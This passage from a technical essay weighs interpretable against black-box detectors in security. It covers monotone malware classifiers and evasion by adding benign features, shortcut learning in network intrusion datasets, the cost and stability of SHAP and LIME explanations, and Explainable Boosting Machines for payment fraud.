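A black box can also have a guarantee without being monotone. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network and used formal verification to calculate its worst-case response to particular insertions and deletions, such as inserting any set of pages from harmless documents. They proved that an average of 92.27% of malicious test files would still be detected after any permitted change. The network's false-positive rate was 0.56%, while earlier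 PDF detectors without such protection had stayed below 0.1%. A company that scans 999,000 harmless files a day would get about 5,600 false alarms instead of fewer than 1,000. Still, some earlier malware detectors hardened by adversarial training had false-positive rates as high as 85%.

These proofs hold only for particular files. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in later work with David Wagner, argue that security needs guarantees for all inputs, because malware changes and a property that holds near known files may fail on new ones. A monotone detector's guarantee applies to any file.

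### The price of the constraint

Wagner was also one of the researchers who first measured on a large scale how much monotonicity reduces a classifier's performance. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used 1.1 million Windows programs that people submitted between 2011 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. The researchers counted a program as malicious if at least four products flagged it.

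Most of the design work went into the features. The researchers went through 13 categories of features and asked how easily an attacker could change each feature in either direction. They dropped those that an attacker could set at will, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts. They reversed others, such as digital signatures. Anyone can strip a signature from a program, but few malware authors can get one from Microsoft or Dell, so the feature became "has no signature from this trusted company". They turned file counts into a series of yes-or-no features, such as "opens at least 32 files". About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

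The team then trained two detectors, each made of 1,000 decision trees. One was monotone and used only these features, and the other was unconstrained and used all the available features. For each of five dates, they trained both on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware at a 1.0% false-positive rate, and the unconstrained one caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The monotone detector's rate was 13 percentage points lower, which the paper's abstract calls a drop of approximately 13%. In relative terms, it caught 17% less malware.

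Both detectors were black boxes, so the gap doesn't measure the handicap from requiring interpretability. It doesn't isolate the effect of monotonicity either, because the monotone detector also had half as many features. The age of the training data affected detection more than the monotonicity constraint did. When the researchers trained the detectors on data up to March 2013 and tested them on files from June 2014, the monotone detector caught 44.3% of the malware and the unconstrained one caught 46.6%, both with false-positive rates around 4%.

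Whether the constraint is worth its price depends on how often attackers evade the unconstrained detector. Let d_u be the share of malware that the unconstrained detector catches on clean data, d_m the share that the monotone one catches, and e the share of the unconstrained detector's catches that additions would let through. The monotone detector catches more when

d_m > d_u(1 − e), which means e > 1 − d_m/d_u

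A company that receives 1,000 malicious files a day would catch 750 with the unconstrained detector, which has a 75% detection rate, and 620 with the monotone detector, which has a 62% rate. The monotone detector catches more once attackers get more than 130 of those 750 files past the unconstrained one, so the break-even point is 130/750, or about 17%. Across Incer and colleagues' five test dates, it ranged from 10% to 26%.

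A defender can use both detectors together. Incer and colleagues built a combined detector that raises an alarm if either part does, and tightened the thresholds to keep its false-positive rate near 1%. Over the five dates, it caught 75% of unmodified malware on average, as much as the unconstrained detector alone at a similar false-positive rate. The monotone part caught 56% of the malware, and attackers could not hide any of those files by adding to them. The defender would therefore keep three quarters of the detections even if attackers evaded the unconstrained part completely. A rule that allowed only interpretable models would forbid this combination if either part were too complicated to follow.

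Other early work suggested that the constraint need not reduce accuracy much. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) describes a network with no negative weights that missed 6.29% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.75%, better than the defences it was meant to improve on. But the paper also notes that such a network can't learn a rule about harmless features, even when the rule would be very useful. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that small losses on clean data are acceptable because an undefended detector's accuracy under attack may be close to zero.

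Security companies took up the idea quickly. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), by researchers at Kaspersky, applied it to logs of what a program does while running. Each new line in the log can only raise the program's suspicion score or leave it unchanged, so later harmless actions can't cancel an alarm.

Microsoft deployed its first monotone models in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues' work. They were logistic regressions, which can be interpretable, but Microsoft chose them because they resist evasion. By 2019 it was running three alongside its unconstrained models. The monotone models detected less malware overall, as expected, but one of them blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. They are meant for malware like LockerGoga, ransomware whose makers signed it with a trusted certificate. The models ignore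 certificates, so a signature can't lower the score. The 200,000 devices show that the constraint is useful in practice, but Microsoft does not report how many attacks its other models stopped, so the figure can't be used to estimate what share of attackers add features to evade detection.

Microsoft feeds the outputs of all its models into a final model that makes the decision. The guarantee holds for the whole system only if, in this last step, a benign score from one model can never cancel a malicious score from another. Incer and colleagues' either-or rule meets that condition automatically.

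### Interpretable and opaque detectors for Android apps

The most direct evidence on interpretability comes from research on Android malware. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced a detector that runs on the phone and shows the user which features of an app look malicious. The detector is a linear model that gives each permission, function call or internet address in an app a weight and adds up the weights to get a score. Arp and colleagues reported that it caught 94% of the malware in a large dataset with few false alarms.

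Twelve years later, Herzog and colleagues compared DREBIN with eleven other published detectors and several of their own, on 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. Their version of DREBIN has 10,000 weights, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but a typical app contains only about fifty of the corresponding features, so an analyst could check a single classification by hand.

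The researchers trained every detector on apps from 2021, used the first half of 2022 for tuning and reported results for the next 30 months. Each month, they updated every detector using the correct labels for 400 new apps. For most detectors, these were the apps whose classification was least certain. This imitates a team of analysts with limited time. The attacks added up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps to each malicious app. The strongest attacker had white-box knowledge of the detector and at each step added the fragment that lowered the detector's score most.

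Scores are F1, in per cent. In the middle column, the altered apps were added to the monthly pool that analysts might label. In the last column, they were left out, so the detectors never learned from the attack.

| Detector | Type | Clean | Attacked, can learn from it | Attacked, cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Linear | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DREBIN, non-negative weights | Linear, monotone | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
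| LightGBM | Tree ensemble | 38.1 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| DRMD | Neural network | 43.6 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSets, unconstrained | Neural network | 48.1 | 36.7 | 2.3 |
| MalSets | Neural network, monotone | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

All these scores are low because the test is hard. Only about 9.5% of the test apps are malicious, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period never appeared in the training year. A program that flagged every app would have an F1 of about 17%, which makes the non-negative DREBIN look weak as well as robust. Herzog and colleagues compare F1 scores rather than detection rates at a matched false-positive rate, so the table doesn't show how many attacks each detector would catch for the same number of false alarms.

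The clearest result is the failure of the original DREBIN. Anyone can see why it flagged an app, but the attack got every app DREBIN had detected past it, even when the detector could learn from the altered apps. DREBIN gave negative weights to many features of harmless software, so the attacker only had to add enough of those features. Even random fragments, chosen with no knowledge of the detector, got about 67% of the detected apps past DREBIN and 62% past the average detector without a monotone constraint.

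Requiring DREBIN's weights to be non-negative protected it completely against attacks that add features. The constrained model is as easy to interpret as the original, but its clean F1 was 6.9 points lower. Limiting the size of each weight was far less effective. SEC-SVM, another linear model, does this so that no single feature counts for too much, but its F1 still fell from 26.9 to 5.5 under attack because an attacker can add many features with small negative weights.

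Making only some of a network's weights non-negative also failed to protect it. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer, the network's clean F1 fell by 20 points and the white-box attacker still evaded it every time. *Mal2GCN* (2021) describes the same problem in a different kind of network, which resisted the insertion of harmless code only when both of its parts had non-negative weights. It also cites studies in which attackers evaded an earlier non-negative network that its designers had expected to be robust in theory.

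Some black boxes still beat the non-negative DREBIN when they could learn from the attack. DRMD scored 32.3 and the unconstrained DeepSets 36.7, while the non-negative DREBIN scored 23.6. Both black boxes stayed ahead even when the attacker kept altering the malware until the detector was confident that it was harmless, to keep the altered apps from reaching an analyst. DRMD then scored 34.1 and DeepSets 30.3. Most other black boxes did worse than the non-negative DREBIN, including LightGBM and a random forest, which scored 7.5.

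The last column shows how much the successful detectors relied on analysts. Without correctly labelled examples of the attack, DRMD's F1 fell to zero. Learning from one attack also may not help against the next. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) trained a Windows malware detector to resist two kinds of attack and found that training against one gave no protection against the other. A defender with a fast, well-staffed team could reasonably prefer the retrained black box, but one who learns of new attacks months late would do better with the monotone linear model.

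These evasion rates allow a rough estimate of how common attacks must be before a monotone detector becomes the better choice. If random additions get 62% of detected malware past an unconstrained detector, about 28% of malware authors would have to try them to reach the 17% break-even point from Incer and colleagues' data. If every attacker succeeded as often as the white-box one, which evaded the average unconstrained detector 96% of the time, 18% would be enough. The estimate mixes old Windows malware with recent Android malware, and Herzog and colleagues deliberately used heavy attacks, calculating their effect on the features instead of rebuilding and running every app.

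### How MalSets gets more from the same constraint

MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' own design, is as robust as the non-negative DREBIN and scores 14.8 points higher. It differs in how it combines features. DREBIN adds them up, whereas MalSets first describes each feature by 200 numbers and, for each of the 200 positions, keeps only the largest value found in the app. If S is the app's set of features and v_j(s) is the j-th number for feature s, then

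r_j(S) = max over s in S of v_j(s)

score(S) = b + Σ_j w_j · r_j(S), with every w_j ≥ 0

Adding features to S can raise a maximum but never lower it, and no weight is negative, so the score can't fall. The network that produces the 200 numbers needs no constraint, so it can be as complicated as its designers like. If a non-negative sum replaces the maximum, many slightly suspicious features add up, and a large harmless app can score as high as a small malicious one. When Herzog and colleagues made this change in MalSets, F1 fell from 38.4 to 36.3.

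MalSets can also handle features that were absent from its training data. A text encoder from OpenAI turns each feature's name into numbers, so a new function whose name resembles a familiar one gets similar numbers. DREBIN uses only its 10,000 known features and so ignores more than 70% of a typical app's contents. Ignoring features is a particular problem for monotone detectors, because if a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, no monotone detector can flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues report that this limit affects 32% of malware with the 10,000 features and 3% with all of them.

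However, the monotone constraint that gives MalSets its guarantee also lowers its F1 on clean data by about a fifth. The same network without the constraint scored 48.1.

MalSets is less interpretable than DREBIN because nobody can follow how the text encoder and the network turn a function's name into 200 numbers. The formula still allows a partial explanation, because each of the 200 maxima comes from one feature. An analyst could therefore list the features that set the score, at most 200 of them, with the exact contribution of each. For example, the analyst could see that a particular internet address raised the score by two points, but not why the network assigned it those points.

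The opaque encoder may not be essential. In the unconstrained version, a simple method that breaks names into short runs of characters worked as well as OpenAI's model. A monotone version with no encoder and a fixed list of 100,000 features scored 40.5, slightly more than MalSets, although its confidence predicted its errors less reliably. Because its network processes each feature separately, a table with 200 numbers for every feature could replace the network. The table would be far too long to read, but every verdict would reduce to looking up numbers, taking maxima and adding. On this benchmark, requiring a detector that a person can check in the ordinary linear form lowers F1 under attack by about 15 points, and a less strict definition of "interpretable" might recover most of that loss.

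A defender could instead keep an opaque detector and attach a post-hoc explanation such as SHAP. This is risky for malware because many features overlap. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) analyses both common versions of the method. One fills in missing features with values from other files, so it tests the detector on combinations that no real program has. The other respects the links between features but splits credit among them, so if a detector uses one feature and m − 1 others carry the same information, each of the m features gets 1/m of the credit.

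Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program to hide its contents, might leave four such traces in a file. If the detector uses only one of them, three quarters of the credit goes to the three it ignores. Mohseni and colleagues added redundant features to the data for two fixed detectors, and the credit moved away from the features in use, much as the formula predicts, while performance didn't change. They also prove that a feature the detector ignores can appear to be evidence of malware in one dataset and evidence of harmlessness in another. An analyst who relied on such an explanation to find what attackers could exploit might strengthen the wrong part of the detector. DREBIN's weights are the calculation itself, so its owner could have found the dangerous negative ones by sorting them.

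### Attacks outside the guarantee

A monotone detector is only as safe as its assumptions about what attackers can do. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors could not obtain a trusted company's signature, but Microsoft reports that some have impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues made such fraud harder by accepting only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones. However, an attacker who stole one of those companies' signing keys could lower a feature that the proof assumes attackers can only raise.

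Attackers can also remove or disguise malicious features. Herzog and colleagues do not test this. They cite work showing that it is feasible, but they consider doing it without breaking the malware an open problem. If it became easier, monotone detectors would lose some of their advantage. On Incer and colleagues' figures, if attackers could hide 10% of the malware that a monotone detector would otherwise catch, the break-even point would rise from 17% to 26%, because the detector would have to make up for those losses too.

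Monotonicity does not prevent data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the examples that a detector learns from. They could add features of their malware to harmless apps so that the detector learns, at its monthly retraining, that those features are common in good software. In a linear model with non-negative weights, this can reduce the weights of those features to zero, and the malware would then pass without the attackers adding anything to it.

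## Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detector examines the traffic between computers. Computers send data in packets, and each packet starts with headers that give the sender's and receiver's addresses, the port (a number that stands for a service, such as 22 for remote login) and technical settings. Some detectors read the packets' bytes directly. Others read flow records, which summarize an exchange between two machines with figures such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, and the gaps between packets. Encryption often hides what the packets contain, so detectors have to rely on headers, sizes and timing.

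Owners of real networks seldom share recordings of their traffic, partly for privacy and partly because the recordings reveal how their systems work. Researchers therefore often build a small test network, run harmless programs and attacks on it, and record the traffic. Detectors trained on these recordings often score above 99%. They may have learned to recognise attacks, but they may also have learned to recognise the machine that launched the attacks or the afternoon on which the researchers ran them. Researchers call relying on such incidental clues shortcut learning. Arp and colleagues' Android detector also took a shortcut when it learned to tell app stores apart. Shortcuts can also distort comparisons between interpretable and black-box detectors, because one kind may be better able to exploit them than the other.

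### Small trees extracted from published detectors

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, looked for shortcuts with a tool called Trustee, which imitates a black box with a decision tree small enough to read. It works as follows:

1. Run the black box on its training data and use its verdicts as the labels, in place of the true ones.
2. Train a tree on a random part of the data (30% is the suggested start). Find the items on which the tree and the black box disagree, and add them to the data again so that later trees see more of them. Do this 50 times and keep the tree that agrees best with the black box.
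3. Prune this tree to the few branches that handle the most items, for example the top ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, and return the tree that agrees most with the others.

The researchers applied Trustee to seven published systems whose code and data were public, and described four in detail. One was a neural network that separated VPN traffic from ordinary traffic by reading the first 784 bytes of each session. Its designers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee's decision tree tested three bytes, all from headers, and agreed with the network on every test case. The ordinary samples in the dataset contained an Ethernet header that about 90% of the VPN samples lacked, so the same position held a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the other samples.

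To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues overwrote those three bytes in the VPN samples with values from ordinary traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN sample, but its F1 stayed at 95.5%. It fell to 85.6% when they altered 32 header bytes, and to 39.8%, little better than guessing, when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network used many shortcuts, and the tree had captured one of them. This is an extreme case of Rudin's warning about post-hoc explanations, since the two models agreed perfectly on the test data but worked differently.

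Another case was a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular recording of network traffic with 13 kinds of attack. The forest perfectly detected one of them, Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. Pruning the 899-node imitation tree revealed that the size of the server's largest reply was enough to identify the attack. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attack tool had kept its connections open between requests. They then ran 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after stealing data, and the forest missed all of them.

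The nPrintML detector treats every bit of the packet headers as a separate feature, 4,480 in total, and had an F1 of 99.9% on the same recording. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value that depends on the operating system and drops at each router. The attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 came from outside the test network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter was enough to tell them apart. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other leading features, retraining as they went, until only one header field was left, and F1 was still 99.0%. On traffic from their own campus, average F1 was 28.2%, and the detector missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The campus labels came from another intrusion detector, so some may be wrong, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain missing every flow.

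The fourth system, Kitsune, learns what normal traffic looks like and gives unusual traffic a higher score. In a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices, its scores depended mainly on the number of packets. When the researchers slowed the attack down, the scores fell into the range of harmless traffic. Arp and colleagues had already found that a simple boxplot method, which flags values far outside the usual range, did about as well as Kitsune on this recording.

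Jacobs and colleagues consider it generally impractical to replace black boxes with interpretable models in network security. In their VPN experiment, however, a decision tree with only three checks matched the neural network on every test case, which doesn't support that view. The result doesn't support interpretable models either, because neither model had learned what VPN traffic looks like. They also caution that a handful of reproducible systems cannot represent the whole field.

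### What later audits found

Deleting a suspicious feature may leave others that carry the same information, as nPrintML showed. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes collecting the data again instead. The researchers trained four models on campus traffic and ran Trustee on each. The top parts of the resulting trees were identical and used the time-to-live field, because almost all the machines generating harmless traffic had the same value. After the researchers changed the collection to remove this shortcut, the trees used the initial window size instead, a setting that computers exchange when they open a connection, so the researchers changed the collection again.

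Others have found faults in the standard datasets. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examined CIC-IDS-2017 and its 2018 successor. Known faults in such recordings include labels that depended on the attacker's address and the time of recording. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) re-examined the VPN dataset that Jacobs and colleagues had used and found that identifiers in the traffic could reveal which application produced it, more for some applications than for others. Newer datasets are not necessarily more reliable. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) notes that many recent ones remain largely unknown and unanalysed.

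An audit of one newer dataset shows how such faults affect the choice between interpretable models and black boxes. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied 3.6 million flows from a test network of connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, a single machine had sent 99.5% of the attack flows. The dataset's creators had also recorded each category in its own time window. Roy and Minu trained a linear model and three black boxes on different sets of columns, and tested them on recording sessions that were not in the training data. The scores are the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless traffic, in per cent:

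| Columns | Linear | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic behaviour, ports, application data, addresses | 89.9 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Traffic behaviour only | 90.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Traffic behaviour and time of recording | 90.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 84.1 |

In the bottom row, LightGBM beats the linear model by 8.7 points, but that row alone exaggerates how much detection suffers when the model must be interpretable. Most of the gap comes from including the times. Decision trees can learn that everything outside certain hours is harmless, while a weighted sum cannot pick out several separate periods. Without the times, the gap shrinks to two points, and in the top row the linear model comes first. These smaller differences are uncertain because most of the scores varied by six to eight points (one standard deviation) across three random divisions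 of the sessions.

A shortcut like this helps any model with the right form to use it, whether or not the model is a black box. A single readable decision tree could have exploited the times as easily as LightGBM did, whereas the neural network did worse with them than without them.

### A detector built from readable patterns

Pai, Kang and Chung (2024), in *An Interpretable Generalization Mechanism for Accurately Detecting Anomaly and Identifying Networking Intrusion*, proposed a rule learner that is meant to be interpretable from the start. Interpretable Generalization looks for combinations of values that occur in attacks and never in harmless traffic, or the reverse:

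1. Turn each flow into a set of tokens, one per column. Numbers become rounded distances from the column's average, in standard deviations.
2. Take every pair of attack flows in the training data and keep the tokens they share. Each shared set is a candidate pattern, and so is each complete flow. Do the same for pairs of harmless flows.
3. Discard any attack pattern that some harmless flow contains in full, and any harmless pattern that some attack flow contains in full.
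4. Give each surviving pattern a score of f × n², where f is how often it came up in training and n is its number of tokens. Long, frequent patterns therefore count most.
5. For a new flow, add up the scores of the attack patterns it contains (A) and of the harmless patterns it contains (N). Flag the flow if A ≥ N. Also flag it if N is unusually low, below μ − rσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores and the user chooses r.

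Suppose the training data contain three TCP attacks on port 22: a short flow with little data, a short flow with a lot of data, and a medium-length flow with no data. The first two share the pattern {TCP, port 22, short}, and each shares only {TCP, port 22} with the third. If the data also contain a harmless long TCP session on port 22, the detector discards the two-token pattern because the harmless session matches it. It keeps the three-token pattern, with a score of 1 × 3² = 9. A new short TCP flow on port 22 with a moderate amount of data then gets an attack score of A = 9. If the flow contains no harmless pattern, its harmless score is N = 0 and the detector flags it. An analyst can see that the combination {TCP, port 22, short} caused the alarm.

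A flow that matches nothing has A = N = 0, so the detector flags it as well. This helps it catch new attacks, but unfamiliar harmless software will also set off alarms.

Two papers from 2025 extended the method. Chung, Huang and Pai (2025), in *Multi-Granular Discretization for Interpretable Generalization in Precise Cyberattack Identification*, rounded the numbers at several levels of coarseness. On UKM-IDS20, a dataset of 12,887 flows, this raised average precision from 89.6% to 94.1%, with recall close to 100%. *GPU-Accelerated Interpretable Generalization for Rapid Cyberattack Detection and Forensics* moved the search for patterns to a graphics card. After training on 10% of NSL-KDD, a dataset of 148,517 records derived from data for a 1999 competition, the detector achieved 95.7% recall and 97.3% precision on the rest.

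Those precision figures look good because attacks make up about 31% of UKM-IDS20 and 48% of NSL-KDD. Working backwards from the class sizes gives false-positive rates of roughly 1.4% to 3.4% on UKM-IDS20 and 2.5% on NSL-KDD. At 2.5%, the company from the first section would get about 25,000 false alarms a day from its 999,000 harmless items.

Chung and colleagues write that the method can equal or surpass deep black boxes, but neither 2025 paper trained one. One compares the new version with the old, and the other compares the graphics card with an ordinary processor, so the results cannot show whether making the method interpretable reduces its performance. Kolicic, Caron and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of model on a neighbouring task, detecting phishing links, in *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems*. On about 11,000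 web addresses, a neural network had an AUC of 0.978, and two interpretable models that add up one contribution per column had 0.969 and 0.952.

The flaws in the datasets also affect Interpretable Generalization. The training and test flows come from the same recordings, so a pattern that reflects the test network will work equally well on both. Pai and colleagues deliberately keep every column, including any that could serve as a shortcut. Before splitting the data, they also delete flows that look identical after rounding but have different labels. This removes some of the hardest cases from the test, using labels that a deployed detector would not have.

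The method makes shortcuts easier to find, since its owner could search the patterns for a particular address or time-to-live value. But there can be too many patterns for anyone to read. Training on 90% of one dataset of 14,174 records produced 8.3 million. A verdict that adds up thousands of patterns would also be hard to follow, even though each one is clear. By the standard of a short rule list, the larger versions of this detector are hardly interpretable.

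### The cost and stability of explanations

Defenders who keep a black box and explain its alarms afterwards pay in computing time. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* measured this cost on a desktop-class computer with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees. For a single flow, explaining took 9 to 25 times as long as predicting. For 5,000 flows at once, the difference was far larger:

| Model | Predicting | Explaining | Ratio |
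|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s | 13,026 |
| XGBoost | 0.004 s | 1.5 s | 358 |
| Random forest | 0.025 s | 701 s | 28,217 |

The ratios grow because batches speed up prediction far more than explanation. All three models predicted hundreds or thousands of times faster in batches, but XGBoost's explanations became only about eleven times faster per flow, and the other two models' explanations hardly changed in speed. XGBoost and the random forest were almost equally good at detection, yet explaining the forest took 476 times as long. Explaining all 3.1 million test flows would take about 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost. The single tree hardly needs TreeSHAP, because the path from its first split to its prediction is already an exact explanation.

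Few defenders need to explain every flow. If 0.1% of a million flows were attacks, XGBoost would raise about 5,600 alarms at its measured error rates, and explaining them would take under two seconds. The random forest would raise about 3,200, which would take eight minutes to explain. However, explaining only alarms leaves every missed attack unexplained. The paper tested a compromise that also explains flows judged harmless if the model's estimated chance of an attack exceeds a very low threshold. On test data that were half attacks, this covered about 95% of the missed attacks and saved 23% of the work for XGBoost. These times are a lower limit for many real installations, because a cheap device at the edge of a network would be slower than the test computer.

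Explanations can also change when the traffic barely does. The same paper altered traffic statistics such as packet size and timing by about 1% of their normal spread, keeping only changes that left the model's verdict the same and its confidence nearly unchanged. For XGBoost, the typical change replaced one of the five most important features in the explanation. The random forest and the single tree usually kept all five. In all three models, the credit given to each feature shifted more for attacks than for harmless flows, which is a problem because analysts most need to understand the attacks.

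A stable explanation isn't necessarily correct. Tools such as LIME alter a network flow many times and record how the detector's verdict changes, but some of the altered flows could never exist. For example, a flow that doesn't use TCP might get TCP settings, or its average packet size might exceed its maximum. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, prove that if an explanation tool tests only possible flows, it gives the same explanation for any two detectors that behave alike on them. If it also tests impossible flows, two detectors that agree on all real traffic can get different explanations.

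They then built a version of LIME that repairs impossible flows and compared it with the original on twelve combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, the original named the same top features on every run, while the repaired version's lists overlapped by only 57.5% on average. In five of the twelve, the result of a standard test of whether an explanation matches the model switched between positive and negative. The repaired version also samples flows differently, so the repairs may not explain the whole change, but the original's perfect consistency evidently depended partly on how it chose its flows. Different tools also disagreed about the same detector. For one neural network on NSL-KDD, the rankings by LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14, slightly below the average of zero expected for random rankings.

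### What a comparison has to control

Comparing an interpretable detector with an opaque one can measure the performance lost to interpretability only if neither has seen the test traffic. Roy and Minu found that LightGBM's attack recall rose by up to 14 points when they split flows at random, which puts parts of the same session in both the training and test data. They did not repeat this with the linear model, but flexible models are usually better at memorising, so a random split probably exaggerates the loss. Exact duplicates cause the same problem. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* found that they made up 54.8% of the valid rows in CICIoT2023, a dataset of 46.8 million flows.

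After removing the copies, that paper compared four detectors, with these results on the same test:

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real, if 0.1% of flows are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 30.8% | 0.3% |
| Single decision tree | 97.2% | 0.97% | 9% |
| XGBoost | 97.2% | 0.46% | 17% |
| Random forest | 96.9% | 0.23% | 30% |

The last column applies the precision formula from the first section. The tree and XGBoost have nearly equal F1 scores (98.54% and 98.56%) because about 95% of the test flows are attacks, but on an ordinary network the tree would produce twice as many false alarms for the same number of detections. Calling the tree interpretable is also generous, since it can be 20 levels deep. An analyst can follow one verdict through at most 20 questions, but could not take in the whole tree. The logistic regression is much easier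 to read but performs far worse, so how much interpretability handicaps defenders depends on which interpretable model they use. None of these studies tried an Explainable Boosting Machine, which might have done better.

Even this comparison may involve a shortcut. One column in CICIoT2023 has a median of exactly 10 for harmless flows and 100 for attacks, which looks more like a setting of the recording software than a property of attacks. When the paper's author removed the column, XGBoost's F1 hardly changed. The author concluded that the model did not depend on that column alone, but Jacobs and colleagues regard this pattern as a strong sign that the data contain other shortcuts.

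Results also need to be separate for each kind of attack. On traffic behaviour alone, the two-point gap between Roy and Minu's linear model and their random forest hides these recall figures:

| Attack | Linear | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 94.0% | 99.96% |
| Network scanning | 91.9% | 99.96% |
| Password guessing | 28.8% | 98.4% |
| Injection of false device messages (MQTT) | 45.9% | 88.8% |
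| Traffic interception (ARP spoofing) | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| Hidden signals in DNS lookups | 0% | 0% |

The linear model misses most password guessing, but this barely affects its overall score because only 223 of the 741,907 attack flows are password guessing. For the last two attacks, the choice of model makes almost no difference because the columns don't contain enough information for any of the four models. Better measurements would help a defender more there than permission to use a black box. Roy and Minu do not report false-positive rates for these figures, so a stricter threshold could explain part of the linear model's weaker results.

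The remaining control is to test on a second set of attacks, ideally from a different network. A small change to an existing tool was enough to produce the 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks, and detection fell from a perfect score to zero. Researchers could run the same test on an interpretable model and a black box trained on the same flows. They would use separate data to set both models' thresholds to the same low false-positive rate. If the black box still caught more of the new attacks across several splits of the data, the difference would be a real loss in detection due to interpretability.

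## Payment fraud and money laundering

Payment records are tables of amounts, countries and account ages, the kind of data on which Rudin and colleagues expect interpretable models to do well. Fraud detection is still a hard test for these models. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) built the Bank Account Fraud (BAF) datasets to reproduce its difficulties. Each dataset contains a million applications for online bank accounts, spanning eight months and generated by a neural network to resemble a real bank's records. Fraudsters apply under stolen or invented identities, then run up the credit line. Only 0.85% to 1.5% of applications are fraudulent, depending on the month.

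Fraudsters also adapt. To imitate this, one BAF dataset has extra columns that help identify fraud in the first six months but not in the last two. Detectors trained on the first six months did much worse on the last two than when the columns stayed useful. The best detectors on the basic dataset were not always the best on this one.

Correct labels come late, because a payment with a stolen card may look normal until the cardholder disputes it. Some labels never come, because a bank that rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether the applicant was a fraudster.

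An analyst who blocks a payment or reports a customer may also have to justify the decision, and in some cases the law requires it. False alarms can also fall more heavily on some groups. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of LightGBM on the basic dataset, and the best-performing versions flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones.

### How an additive model scores a payment

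The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) gives each payment a score of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the estimated chance of fraud, β₀ is a baseline, and the curves fⱼ and pair terms fᵢⱼ give the points that each column or pair of columns adds. According to *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced the software, training cycles repeatedly through the columns, making a very small correction to one curve at each step. The corrections are so small that the order of the columns doesn't matter. Ordinary boosted trees also add up many small corrections, but a single correction can involve several columns, so nobody can separate the columns' contributions afterwards.

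Suppose someone makes a $900 purchase at 3 a.m. from an account that is two days old, and the card comes from a different country than the buyer. An EBM might score it like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −6.0 |
| Amount: $900 | +1.2 |
| Account age: two days | +1.1 |
| Card and buyer in different countries | +1.5 |
| Time: 3 a.m. | +0.4 |
| Pair: new account and large amount | +0.8 |
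| Total | −1.0 |

The estimated chance of fraud is 1 / (1 + e^1.0), or 27%. With the baseline alone, it would be 0.25%. If the account were five years old, its age might contribute −0.9 points and the pair might contribute nothing. The total would then be −3.8, which gives a 2.2% chance of fraud. An analyst can see exactly how much the new account counted against the buyer.

An EBM's explanations are useful to a fraud analyst only if the data columns mean something. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, trained an EBM on a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013. To protect privacy, the data's owners had replaced all but two of the columns with mathematical mixtures of the original values, called V1 to V28. The EBM's explanation of one fraudulent payment shows that V14 contributed most,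 which would not help an analyst talking to the cardholder by phone.

### Interpretable models against black boxes on fraud data

On those card payments, the EBM had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for logistic regression, 0.977 for XGBoost and 0.976 for a random forest. These results favour the interpretable models only weakly, because the differences are small and only 492 of the payments are fraudulent. All the models also used the 18 columns that were most important in the EBM, which may have favoured it.

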